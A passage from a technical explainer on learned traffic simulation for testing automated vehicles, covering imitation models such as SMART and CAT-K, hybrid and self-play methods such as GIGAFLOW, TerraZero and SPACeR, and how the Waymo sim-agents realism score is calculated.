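The program makes the tokens that produced a scene more likely if the scene scores 0.80, which makes A positive, and less likely if it scores 0.70. To preserve what the network learned from the recordings, a penalty keeps it close to its earlier version, and a final round of CAT-K follows.

| Change | Version of the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K compared with the published SMART (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024 | 0.7591 | 0.7702 |
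| CAT-K compared with a better-tuned SMART (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024 | 0.7671 | 0.7702 |
| CAT-K compared with SMART (Pei and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.7814 | 0.7846 |
| SMART-R1 compared with CAT-K alone (Pei and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.7846 | 0.7858 |

The second row measures the effect of CAT-K more fairly than the first, because the first also includes gains from a new token vocabulary and better settings. The third row shows almost the same gain on another version of the score.

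SMART-R1's gain is only 0.0012 and depends on careful tuning. When Pei and colleagues changed the threshold from 0.77 to 0.78 in a smaller test, the score fell by 0.0013. Three standard reinforcement learning methods made the model worse than CAT-K alone. The reward was also the measure of success, so the higher score is not independent evidence of more realistic driving, though the score's components for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights all improved slightly.

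### What more data buys

Language models improved greatly as developers trained larger networks on more text. Wu and colleagues looked for the same effect in traffic models, using 2.2 million scenes from Waymo, nuPlan and a private collection, or about a billion motion tokens. They trained four networks with between 1 million and 101 million parameters. Each tenfold increase in size reduced the prediction error, measured by the logarithmic objective, by about 30%. All four networks were trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment did not test whether more recordings would help. Better prediction improved the simulation only slightly. On the 2024 benchmark, the largest SMART scored only 0.0023 more than the version with 7 million parameters, and CAT-K improved that smaller version by more.

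More recordings from different places should still help models handle unfamiliar streets. When Wu and colleagues trained SMART only on nuPlan and tested it on Waymo's scenes, recorded in other areas, it scored 0.7210 instead of 0.7591. Its score for keeping to the road fell most. Training it for one pass through Waymo's training data restored the scores for interactions and road-keeping, but not those for speed and acceleration. A developer entering a new city may therefore need only a modest amount of local data.

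Adding training data can also hurt performance. Wu and colleagues rebuilt a version of the Multiverse Transformer and trained it on a mixture of datasets, and it did worse on Waymo's scenes than the same network trained on Waymo's data alone. They attribute SMART's better transfer to its tokens, which represent slightly different movements from different datasets as the same standard movement. However, turning the map into tokens lowered the scores on familiar data, probably because the network lost fine details of the road.

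### Label noise and sensor fleets

The datasets differ partly because of their sensors. Wu and colleagues suspect that SMART's speeds and accelerations transferred badly because nuPlan and Waymo record positions and headings with different accuracy.

A small error in recorded position causes a large error in the acceleration calculated from it. Suppose one bounding box in a recording at ten frames a second is 5 cm too far forward. The car's apparent speed is then 0.5 m/s too high just before that frame and 0.5 m/s too low just after it, so the car appears to brake at 10 m/s², about as hard as in an emergency stop. Over half-second steps, the same error produces only 0.4 m/s², so tokens that cover more time are less sensitive to it. Tracking software smooths out many such errors, but it can smooth out some real braking too.

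A network trained on labels from tracking software learns the software's systematic errors along with the drivers' behavior. Adding recordings from the same fleet does not remove an error that all the recordings share. A benchmark that uses the same labels can't detect the error and may give a higher score to a model that reproduces it.

### Why near-crashes hardly count

Training minimizes a loss averaged over all the recorded driving, most of which is uneventful. Suppose one example in 100,000 shows a driver responding to a near-crash. A network that gives the right response a probability of 0.1% instead of 50% adds 6.2 to the loss on that example, but only 0.00006 to the average. A tiny improvement in predicting how cars follow their lane would lower the average more than correcting this error. The network can therefore achieve an excellent training loss even if it is almost useless for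 simulating the near-crashes that matter in a safety test.

Doubling the dataset doubles the number of near-crashes, but their share stays the same. Engineers can train the network on the near-crashes more often, but the simulated drivers may then act as if danger were more common than it is, and a few dozen near-crashes still contain only a few dozen people's reactions. Training inside the rollout teaches a simulated driver to return to what the recorded driver did, but most recorded drivers were not in danger, so this training does not supply the missing reactions.

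### Correlation and cause

Cloning teaches a network which conditions tend to accompany an action, but those conditions may not have caused it. At a red light, for example, the car ahead brakes and the driver behind brakes too. A network could learn to brake when the car ahead brakes or when the light is red, and either rule fits nearly all such recordings. If the planner's car then brakes at a green light because a child's ball rolls into the road, a simulated driver behind it that learned to brake only for red lights will hit the planner's car. The car in *Beyond Simulation* that hit a vehicle stopping at a yellow light may have had a fault of this kind, though other faults could produce the same crash.

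The data omits some causes of drivers' behaviour. SMART's data on each road user includes position, heading and size, but not indicators, brake lights or gestures. A driver who sees an indicator and slows to make room appears in the recording as a car that slows for no visible reason just before another car moves in front of it. The network can learn from this that cars move into open gaps, but not that drivers open gaps for cars that signal, so the simulated cars in a test don't respond to the planner's indicator.

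Lin and colleagues found a related problem in their own training data. To train the network on displaced positions, their program repeatedly chose the path that best matched the next four seconds of the recording and moved the car along the first half-second of that path. The car's past positions then contained hints about its future. For example, a car that was about to turn left might already be slightly too far left. The trained network's score for speed and acceleration rose from 0.421 to 0.445, but its score for interactions fell from 0.805 to 0.775. It had apparently learned to rely on the hints instead of the surrounding traffic, and a simulation contains no such hints because the future is not known. Matching only the next half-second removed the problem and brought the interaction score to 0.810.

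Despite these failures, learned road users can react to the vehicle under test. In ReactSim-Bench, the best of them were at fault for hitting it far less often than replayed traffic was. But more recordings will improve their reactions only if the recordings separate the possible causes of a driver's reaction, for example by including cars that brake at green lights.

### The cut-in as a spread of responses

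In the cut-in scene, the replayed car always crashes and the IDM car always brakes, but a learned model gives a range of outcomes. Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 rollouts in which the vehicle under test pulls in 12 m ahead of the faster car. The driver behind might brake gently in 900 of them, move to the other lane in 80, and do nothing and crash in 20.

The manoeuvre's 2% crash rate in simulation may not match its crash rate on the road. Suppose the training data contain only 40 cut-ins at a similar gap and speed, and all 40 drivers reacted in time. The true share of drivers who fail to react could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level, or it could be far below 2%. The 20 crashes would then reflect how the network generalises from other situations, and perhaps how it drifts, more than anything drivers did. Running a million rollouts would measure the model's crash rate very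 precisely without bringing it any closer to the rate on the road.

The 40 recorded cut-ins may also be unrepresentative. People choose when to pull in, and many do it because the driver behind has slowed down or left room. A planner that doesn't wait for this will pull in front of drivers who are less prepared than those in the data. Simulated drivers that copy the recorded ones would then give way more readily than real drivers would.

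Most of this uncertainty does not affect the verdict on the cut-in at 12 m, which even slow drivers can handle. It matters much more for the cut-in at 3 m, because the recordings probably contain very few like it. Gaps of 3 m are common in slow queues, where nobody needs to brake hard, and the network may apply what it learned there to the cut-in. Before engineers treat the model's proportions as frequencies, they should count how many similar cut-ins it learned from and check what the drivers behind were doing just before each one.

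## Models that combine data with prior knowledge

Even where recordings are scarce, as they are for the cut-in at 3 m, engineers know that most drivers try to avoid a crash, stay on the road and reach a destination. A hybrid model adds such knowledge to what a network learns from data. The knowledge can be built into the training loss, the model's structure, its inputs or a correction to its output. Self-play relies on it most, because people write the reward and simulation replaces recordings.

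### A collision penalty in training

*TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) trains a network inside the rollout and adds a penalty for collisions. To make the penalty change gradually with distance, Suo and colleagues cover each car with discs and penalise their overlap:

penalty = 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂) if d < r₁ + r₂, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two closest discs, and r₁ and r₂ are their radii. The penalty is 0.25 for two discs with a radius of 0.9 m whose centres are 1.35 m apart. Moving one car 10 cm further away lowers the penalty to 0.19, so the program can calculate which steering or braking would have helped.

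Early in a rollout, the loss depends mainly on how closely the simulated road users match the recording. The collision penalty counts for more later, because a simulated driver may have made a sensible choice that differs from the recorded one, and the recording is then no longer a good guide.

A collision penalty encodes the knowledge that drivers avoid contact, but not how they do so or how often they fail. When Bitzer and colleagues added a direct collision penalty to their motorway model, collisions fell but accelerations became much less realistic. As with the road users in *Apollo World*, a penalty on every car can also lead to false passes, because the car behind learns to prevent a crash when another car cuts in.

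### A route above a learned driver

*MixSim* (Suo, Wong and colleagues, 2023) splits driving into two levels. The upper level is a route, the sequence of lanes that a road user follows through the map. The lower level is a network trained on recordings to model how people drive along a given route. To rerun a recorded scene, the simulator infers each road user's route from its recorded path, and the network determines the rest of its motion.

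This could prevent the false pass on the slip road, where a replayed driver slows from 15 to 10 m/s for a vehicle that has not arrived yet. MixSim would keep only the driver's route, which stays on the main road. The network can then hold 15 m/s because there is nobody to let in, and the planner has to deal with a car beside it at the merging point. An engineer can also change a route, for example to make an oncoming car turn left across the planner's path instead of going straight on.

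*BITS* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) learns both levels. One network predicts a map of probabilities for where a road user will be a few seconds later, and another drives towards a point drawn from that map. If a broken-down car blocks the middle lane, the drawn point determines whether to pass on the left or the right, so the second network does not average the two routes. A hand-written planning rule then compares several candidate movements and favours those that avoid collisions and stay on the road.

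### Destinations, personalities and returns

Engineers can also give the network extra inputs that they can change later. *TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) gives each road user a destination and a "personality", a list of numbers that stays fixed throughout the rollout. In training, a second network derives the personality from the recorded trajectory, so the numbers come to represent whatever distinguishes one driver from another. The numbers have no labels, so an engineer who swaps one personality for another has to watch the result to find out what changed. A destination also doesn't guarantee sensible reactions. TrafficBots V1.5 controlled the car in *Beyond Simulation* that ran into a vehicle stopping at a yellow light.

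*CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) has inputs with a plainer meaning. The researchers first score recorded driving for reaching the goal and for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road edge. The sum of the scores still to come is called the return. The network learns to predict the return G and to choose actions that fit a given return. In simulation, an engineer can shift the predicted distribution P(G) with a single number κ:

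P′(G) ∝ P(G) · exp(κG)

Suppose the network gives a 98% chance that the driver behind avoids contact (G = 1) and a 2% chance of a crash (G = 0) in a simplified version of the cut-in at 12 m. With κ at 0, the simulator uses these chances unchanged. With κ at −4, the crash probability rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × e⁻⁴), or 53%. With κ at +2, it drops to 0.3%.

### Steering the output towards a rule

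Guided generation leaves the trained network alone and corrects its output. It suits diffusion models, which turn noise into trajectories in many small steps. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, write a rule as a function J that grows as the trajectories x break it, and move the trajectories slightly downhill at each step:

x ← x − η∇J(x)

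The gradient ∇J points in the direction in which the violation grows fastest, and η sets the size of the correction. For example, if a rule requires a car to stay below 12 m/s and J is the square of the excess speed, a car at 15 m/s has a gradient of 2 × 3 = 6. With η at 0.1, the first correction lowers its speed to 14.4 m/s. Five corrections would lower it to 13.0 m/s, but between corrections the network moves the trajectory back towards speeds to which it assigns high probability. A follow-up system, CTG++, lets an engineer describe the desired traffic in ordinary language.

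Because the simulator applies the rule only at run time, engineers can change it without retraining the model. They can also specify behavior that makes no sense in the scene. For example, a strong correction can force a car to hold 12 m/s in a queue moving at 5 m/s.

### The price of control

All these methods produce less realistic behaviour as engineers apply stronger control. In the CtRL-Sim example, κ = −4 is useful for checking whether a planner copes with a careless driver behind it, but the 53% crash rate results from that setting and is not an estimate of how often people crash. If the recordings contain no late reactions, the simulated driver's late reaction is itself an extrapolation. When the control is weak, the network may ignore it and keep driving normally.

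Giving a simulated driver the recorded driver's final position as a goal makes the rollout resemble the recording and raises scores that measure this resemblance. But when a new planner controls the automated vehicle, the recorded driver might have been somewhere else after nine seconds. A simulated driver who must still reach the recorded position on time may push past the automated vehicle when a real driver would have waited.

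*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fidelity of imitation models depends on the recordings, and that the Waymo dataset, for instance, contains very few cyclists. A penalty or a goal changes how a network uses its data, but it does not supply encounters that the recordings lack.

### Self-play and GIGAFLOW

Self-play trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning in traffic made up of copies of itself, which provides an unlimited number of encounters. The copies move at random at first and collide constantly, so the policy gets plenty of practice with near-crashes. The traffic improves as the policy does. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far one update can change the policy.

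In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to driving on a far larger scale than earlier researchers. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users, on stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of eight synthetic maps. One network with six million parameters controlled every road user, from pedestrians to lorries. It was trained without any human driving data, and covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

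The reward increases when a road user reaches a goal or stays centred and aligned in its lane. It decreases for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Each road user has its own randomly drawn weight for each term. The network receives the weights of the road user it controls but not those of others, so it has to handle nearby road users whose penalty for running red lights is small. Engineers can later choose the weights to make a simulated driver cautious or aggressive.

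Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward "minimalistic". Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it and describe the approach as labour-intensive and brittle.

With the weights set for safety, GIGAFLOW's drivers averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. They met only careful copies of themselves, so this figure is not comparable with the roughly 829,000 km that human drivers in the United States travel per police-reported crash. On the 2023 version of the Waymo benchmark's realism score, GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, compared with 0.50 for road users that never moved and 0.72 for the recorded humans.

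### A reproduction in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they want to deploy the result. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator that *Pictura* (2026) also extends with features from GIGAFLOW. Their published formulas show how much depends on the weights. Each waypoint earns 0.25, and a collision at speed v (in m/s) costs

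C × (1 + 0.1v), with C drawn at random between 0 and 1

At 15 m/s, a driver with C = 1 loses 2.5, the value of ten waypoints, while a driver with C = 0.05 loses 0.125, the value of half a waypoint. The weights affected behaviour as intended. About 19% of all pairs of drivers include at least one driver with C below 0.1, but these pairs accounted for 49% of the collisions late in training.

The policies drove much worse than GIGAFLOW's, scoring about 30 out of 100 on one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, where GIGAFLOW's scored 93. They had a tenth as many parameters and were trained on far less experience, between 57 and 630 simulated years, none of it on CARLA's maps.

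Some failures came directly from the reward. In this simulator, a red light is a line across the driver's own lane, and crossing it reduces the reward. The better policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to drive around the line. Sisask and colleagues found this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. Sisask and colleagues also report that the GIGAFLOW article is inconsistent about the reward at stop lines, which makes exact reproduction difficult.

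### Conventions that no human uses

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes are in variants of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that driving is probably not such a game. In chess, self-play works because a move that beats a strong copy of the model tends to beat other opponents too. Driving is partly coordination, so how well an action works depends on what other road users do.

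In a simple example, two cars arrive together where a side road joins a main road, and each driver can go or wait. A driver who goes while the other waits gets a reward of 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and a crash gives each driver −1. If main-road drivers initially wait 55% of the time, a side-road driver who goes gets 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, which is better than waiting. Side-road drivers therefore go more often, which gives main-road drivers more reason to wait, until the side road always has priority. If main-road drivers had initially waited 45% of the time, the main road would have ended up with priority instead. Both conventions avoid every crash, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the one human drivers follow.

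Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which one car on a main road and another behind a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road yielded. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed only one scene. The result shows that simulated traffic can be smooth and free of crashes even when cars ignore a basic rule of the road. The team had left out a penalty for crossing stop lines because most of Tartu's are give-way lines, so a better reward might still prevent this behavior.

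The policy also treated pedestrians unusually. When someone was already walking over a crossing, it stopped in front of the crossing in 14% of scenes, drove past behind the person in 71%, and drove through in front of them in 15%.

Such traffic distorts a planner's results in two ways. If the planner is on the main road and has priority, a simulated car may still pull out in front of it and cause a false alarm. If the planner wrongly pulls out from the side road, the simulated car may stop for it, and the planner passes the test. Neither fault shows up when the copies drive only with each other.

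### TerraZero

With TerraZero, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues try to prevent odd driving conventions without using human driving data. TerraZero bases its reward on GIGAFLOW's but trains on real street maps and penalises drivers who fail to stop at stop signs. It also adds scripted road users and obstacles, including cars that follow the IDM, parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and pedestrians who step out between crossings. Some of this traffic never learns the policy's conventions, so the policy can't rely on everyone sharing them.

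TerraZero reached 0.632 on the 2023 version of the realism score, and GIGAFLOW reached 0.619. TerraZero's policy also controlled the pedestrians, which a script moved in GIGAFLOW's entry. Another TerraZero policy, trained only on nuPlan's maps, scored 0.625 on Waymo's scenes, so little of the result depends on training on similar streets.

Training with scripted cars protects a policy against learning conventions that fail in mixed traffic, but the policy also learns the conventions that engineers wrote into those cars. For example, a policy that learns to merge in front of a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) learns to expect that the car behind will always brake immediately.

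### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues use a small amount of human data to select the convention. First they train a behaviour-cloning network τ on recordings. For the 30-minute version they take 200 scenes of nine seconds and use only the path of the recording car, which an expert was driving manually. They then freeze this network, the anchor, and train a new policy π by self-play with the loss

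L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · average of D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o))

where D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ_a τ(a|o) · log[τ(a|o) / π(a|o)]

The first term falls as the policy earns more reward, which is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the policy gives every action a the same probability as the anchor does in the observed situation o. The researchers set λ, the weight of this term, to 0.075.

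If the anchor predicts that people brake in 80% of cases like this one and change lane in the other 20%, a policy that brakes 99.9% of the time has a divergence of 0.88, nearly all of it because the policy so rarely changes lane. The policy can still depart from human habits where the extra reward outweighs the penalty for diverging. At the junction, where both conventions earn the same reward, even a small penalty should be enough to make the policy follow the human one.

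The average covers the situations that the policy reaches, including those caused by its own mistakes, which cloning alone never covers. However, the anchor was trained only on recorded situations, so its output is least reliable when the policy reaches situations very different from those.

### What thirty minutes of data changed

Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving. The researchers then let the policy drive one vehicle in each of 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes, while the other road users replayed their recordings. They compared it with a policy trained by the same self-play without an anchor, and with a version of SMART fine-tuned by CAT-K. The 52 days of data for this imitation model count only the recording car's driving, but the model also learned from the other road users in those scenes.

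| | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made the remaining ones less severe. The share that changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23% to 2%. The anchored drivers also left larger gaps and yielded more at junctions.

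The gain was smaller on other measures. The anchored policy left the road more than twice as often as the unanchored one, so the share of scenes it completed without any error hardly changed (96.8% with the anchor, 96.7% without). Collisions that were not its fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. It drove more slowly, and the replayed cars behind it could not brake to avoid it.

The thirty-minute figure also excludes some of the recorded data. Self-play used the maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes totaling 125 hours. When the researchers used only ten scenes, the at-fault rate rose to about 14%, with or without the anchor. Somebody still has to collect such data, though they are cheaper than demonstrations of good driving.

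### Why the safest drivers were not the most realistic

The imitation model has the highest realism score but more than twice the at-fault collisions of anchored self-play. It was trained to assign high probability to recorded movements, which is close to what the realism score measures. The self-play model was trained primarily to reach its destination without crashing, and secondarily to behave like a human.

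The reward also encourages haste. During training, the value of reaching the goal falls by 1% with each tenth of a second that passes before arrival. Drivers without the anchor took 3.8 seconds on average, at which point the goal is worth 0.68, while drivers with it took 6.4 seconds, at which point the goal is worth 0.53. The anchor also reduced the average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the path from 13.3 m to 5.6 m. Hurrying through an empty junction makes a driver's speed and acceleration less realistic even when it causes no collision.

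Crashes are too rare to affect an average much. The difference between 1.6% and 0.7% is nine scenes in a thousand, and the imitation model can match human speeds and gaps in nearly all the others. More human data did not raise the anchored policy's realism above 0.725. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the anchor, a simple clone, limits it.

The better traffic model depends on the test. Engineers need realistic speeds and gaps to measure how much room a planner usually gets when it merges. When they are looking for crashes the planner causes, simulated vehicles that hit it because of errors in their own model will fill the results with false alarms.

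### The replayed humans could not react

The collision results are weaker evidence than they seem that the policy would interact well with people, because the replayed traffic does not react to it. An assertive merge that a person would have made room for counts as a crash, and an awkward stop that would confuse a person is not penalized. The policy was also given the recorded vehicle's final position, which the imitation model was not. Heading for that point keeps a vehicle near the recorded path, where the replayed traffic leaves room for it.

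The team also trained policies directly against replayed traffic, without self-play. These policies caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes, a lower rate than the anchored policy's, though their training had included no drivers who responded to them. When copies of these policies drove together, the at-fault collision rate was 0.8 to 1.2%. A low collision rate among replayed humans can therefore mislead, because a policy can achieve it by learning how recordings behave.

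The lead over imitation also nearly disappears in harder scenes. In the 200 scenes where the vehicle's path crossed the most other paths, the best anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of runs, compared with 2.7% for the imitation model. The paper's main text, however, states that anchored self-play keeps the same margins in these scenes.

Cornelisse and colleagues repeated these 200 scenes with cars that follow the IDM and can brake. The 30-minute anchor lowered the rate of at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed road users, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among IDM cars. With three hours of data, the rate among IDM cars was 3.6%, close to the 3.8% without an anchor. IDM cars may not react as people do, so it is still unknown whether the anchor helps with human drivers who react.

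In all these tests, the policy drove the vehicle under test. Simulated traffic must instead respond to a planner that may behave strangely. A policy that fits in well among recorded drivers may also do this well, but these tests did not measure it.

### SPACeR

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, had already anchored self-play to a much larger reference model, a SMART-type network with about three million parameters, trained on the Waymo dataset. This reference model evaluates each action using information about the whole scene, while the policy receives information only from within 50 m. After training, the simulator no longer needs the reference model. The finished policy has about 65,000 parameters and simulates 212 scenes a second, compared with 22.5 for the imitation model. Chang and colleagues wanted this speed to test planners in large amounts of reactive traffic.

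SPACeR can use the reference model by adding a likelihood reward of log π_ref(a|s) for each action and by applying a KL penalty. The likelihood reward worked poorly alone because it is highest for the most common action. If most people turn left at a junction, a model that maximizes this reward always turns left. In the team's comparison, adding the likelihood reward to the ordinary reward lowered realism from 0.70 to 0.69, while adding the KL penalty raised it to 0.73. Dropping the reward for reaching a goal brought it to 0.74.

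SPACeR computes its penalty in the opposite direction, as D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). For the policy that has almost stopped changing lane, this gives 0.22 instead of 0.88. For a policy that takes an action half the time when people take it once in a thousand times, it gives 2.8, while Cornelisse and colleagues' version gives 0.7. SPACeR therefore mainly discourages actions that people rarely take, while the other method mainly discourages dropping actions that people do take. The two systems differ in too many other ways for their results to show which penalty works better in traffic.

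In both studies, a mediocre anchor was enough. SPACeR's realism stayed at 0.73 when its anchor had only 0.3 million parameters and scored 0.64 itself. The 30-minute clone, driving alone among replayed road users, completed only 37% of scenes without an error. The policy seems to learn to drive from the reward and to get only a preference among ways of driving from the anchor.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues compared several models on the 2024 version of the realism score, taking the figures for all except TerraZero from Chang and colleagues:

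| | Source of human behaviour | Realism, vehicles | Collisions, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 0.710 | 3.8% | 0.648 |
| TerraZero | none | 0.740 | 0.6% | 0.688 |
| SPACeR | reference model | 0.741 | 3.6% | 0.729 |
| CAT-K | recordings | 0.766 | 6% | not given |

For vehicles, TerraZero's detailed reward and scripted traffic achieved as much realism as SPACeR's reference model. For pedestrians and cyclists, the reference model did clearly better, perhaps because their goals are harder to specify than a car's goal of keeping to its lane. When SPACeR was trained for the vehicle results, its pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded trajectories. As Cornelisse and colleagues object, some of the human influence may have come from those recordings rather than the reference model.

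Chang and colleagues also report that SPACeR is more realistic than SMART, but they tested their own version of SMART, which had only 200 tokens and scored 0.720. The published SMART scored 0.759 on the full benchmark, although the two evaluations cover different scenes and road users.

None of these anchors gives a simulated driver human reaction times in an emergency. A policy that updates every tenth of a second can brake almost at once, and training rewards it for doing so, so the cut-in at 3 m can wrongly pass here too. A policy could learn the human delay from an anchor only if the recordings included emergencies, and half an hour of careful expert driving is unlikely to include one.

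## Measuring whether simulated traffic resembles real traffic

The realism score used to rank models such as SMART and TerraZero comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a public benchmark that Waymo opened in 2023. A recording shows only one way a scene could have continued, so a good measure should not penalise a simulated driver for doing something else that the recorded driver could have done.

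### Why distance to the recorded path fails

The simplest measure is the average distance between simulated and recorded positions. Suppose a driver is waiting at a junction where half of all drivers turn left and half turn right, and the recorded driver turned left. After eight seconds, a simulated car that turns right is perhaps 80 m from the recorded one. A simulated car that never leaves the stop line is only about 40 m away, so it scores better, although hardly any driver would stay there.

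Researchers often make the distance measure more lenient by running many rollouts and counting only the one closest to the recording. If the recorded driver turned left, a model then scores well when one rollout in 32 turns left, even if the other 31 end in a crash. In the first year of the challenge, this measure and the realism score ranked models differently. Wang and colleagues won with MVTE, an enhanced version of their Multiverse Transformer. MVTE had a realism score of 0.517, and its closest rollouts were on average 1.68 m from the recorded paths. QCNeXt, a trajectory-prediction model, came within 1.08 m on average but had a realism score of only 0.392. It matched the recordings much less well on collisions and on staying on the road.

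A low collision rate doesn't show that simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Montali and colleagues point out that a model can reduce its collision rate to zero by never moving.

### From rollouts to a score

WOSAC's test set has about 44,500 scenes. Each contains a map and roughly one second of recorded movement, sampled ten times a second. The entrant's model generates 32 eight-second continuations of each scene, with up to 128 road users, and the entrant uploads the resulting positions and headings. Waymo keeps the recorded continuation secret.

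A scoring program then measures ten features of each road user's movement, such as its speed, its distance from the nearest road user and whether it left the road. For each feature, it sorts the simulated values into a histogram and looks up how probable the recorded values are under that histogram.

Take the speed of one car. Eighty positions in each of 32 rollouts give 2,560 simulated speeds, and the recording gives 80. With illustrative numbers and bins:

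| Speed | Simulated values | Simulated share | Recorded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 m/s | 256 | 10% | 0 |
| 4–8 m/s | 512 | 20% | 20 |
| 8–12 m/s | 1,280 | 50% | 60 |
| 12–16 m/s | 512 | 20% | 0 |
| 16–20 m/s | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The program averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the recorded values and converts the result back:

likelihood = exp[(20 × ln 0.2 + 60 × ln 0.5) / 80] = 0.40

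If the model had repeated the recording 32 times, the simulated shares would be 25% and 75%, and the same calculation would give 0.57. No set of rollouts could score higher on this feature, so the maximum score is below 1. When Montali and colleagues scored the recordings in place of simulated rollouts, they got 0.561 for speed and 0.722 overall.

The program adds 0.1 to the count in every bin, because a recorded value in an empty bin would otherwise have a probability of zero. Such a value still lowers the likelihood a lot. If one of the 80 recorded speeds were 17 m/s instead of 11 m/s, the likelihood would fall from 0.40 to 0.35. A recorded speed of 15.9 m/s, by contrast, falls in a bin with a 20% share.

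Collisions are simpler to score, because the program only checks whether a road user collided at any time during a rollout. If the recorded car did not collide and the simulated one collides in 2 of 32 rollouts, the likelihood of the recorded outcome is about 30/32, or 0.94.

The realism score is the weighted average of the ten likelihoods, averaged over all scenes. Pei and colleagues list the 2025 weights and the results of their model SMART-R1:

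| Feature | Weight | Likelihood | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.3867 | 0.0193 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.4078 | 0.0204 |
| Turning rate | 0.05 | 0.5215 | 0.0261 |
| Change in turning rate | 0.05 | 0.6614 | 0.0331 |
| Distance to nearest road user | 0.10 | 0.3917 | 0.0392 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.9709 | 0.2427 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.8303 | 0.0830 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.6820 | 0.0341 |
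| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.9554 | 0.2388 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.9817 | 0.0491 |
| **Realism score** | 1.00 | | **0.7858** |

The measures of collisions and of leaving the road contribute 0.48 of the 0.79 points. Nearly every road user avoids both, so a model gets most of these points just by keeping its cars on the road and away from each other. The distance to the nearest road user has only a tenth of the weight, although a planner that has to merge depends on how much room other drivers leave.

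The score also depends on how varied the simulated futures are. Montali and colleagues entered one prediction model twice, first repeating its most likely future 32 times and then drawing 32 different futures. The second entry scored 11% higher.

### Who drives the vehicle under test

Entrants also simulate the vehicle under test. Waymo requires them to keep this vehicle's model separate from the model of the other road users, so that somebody could later substitute a different planner. But the score comes from rollouts in which the entrant's models control every road user. Such rollouts can hide faults like that of the learned car that ran into a vehicle stopping at a yellow light. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that tests with planners the entrant does not control would be valuable.

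*AutoWorld* (2026) reports such a test on nuPlan for a diffusion model that also uses raw lidar data. When the model drove all road users, they spent 5.9% of the time off the road, and 94.9% of the motion was physically feasible. When a separate rule-based planner drove the vehicle under test, time off the road rose to 12.7% and feasible motion fell to 89.4%. The planner's own driving may account for some of the change.

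### The same model, three scores

MVTE shows how much Waymo's revisions of the calculation matter, because its rollouts have stayed essentially the same:

| Version of the score | MVTE |
|---|---|
| Original, spring 2023 | 0.517 |
| Corrected, December 2023 | 0.645 |
| 2024 | 0.730 |

The first revision calculated collisions and road departures more accurately. MVTE's likelihood score rose from 0.451 to 0.893 for collisions and from 0.641 to 0.908 for leaving the road, while its scores for other features hardly changed. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, later revisions smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration, and replaced rectangular boxes with rounded capsules when checking for collisions. The 2025 version also accounts for red lights. MVTE's score of 0.730 and the recordings' score of 0.722 come from different versions, so they do not show that MVTE is more realistic than the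 recordings.

Published comparisons still mix versions. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7145 for its own model on the 2025 version. It lists the diffusion model VBD just above that model with 0.7200, which is VBD's score on the 2024 version. *RLFTSim* (2026) recalculates older results with the 2025 weights. Those results have no figure for red lights, so it assumes a perfect likelihood of 1 for every model. For SMART-R1, that assumption would add 0.0009 to the score, which is more than the gap between SMART-R1 and the best published model.

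### The current leaders

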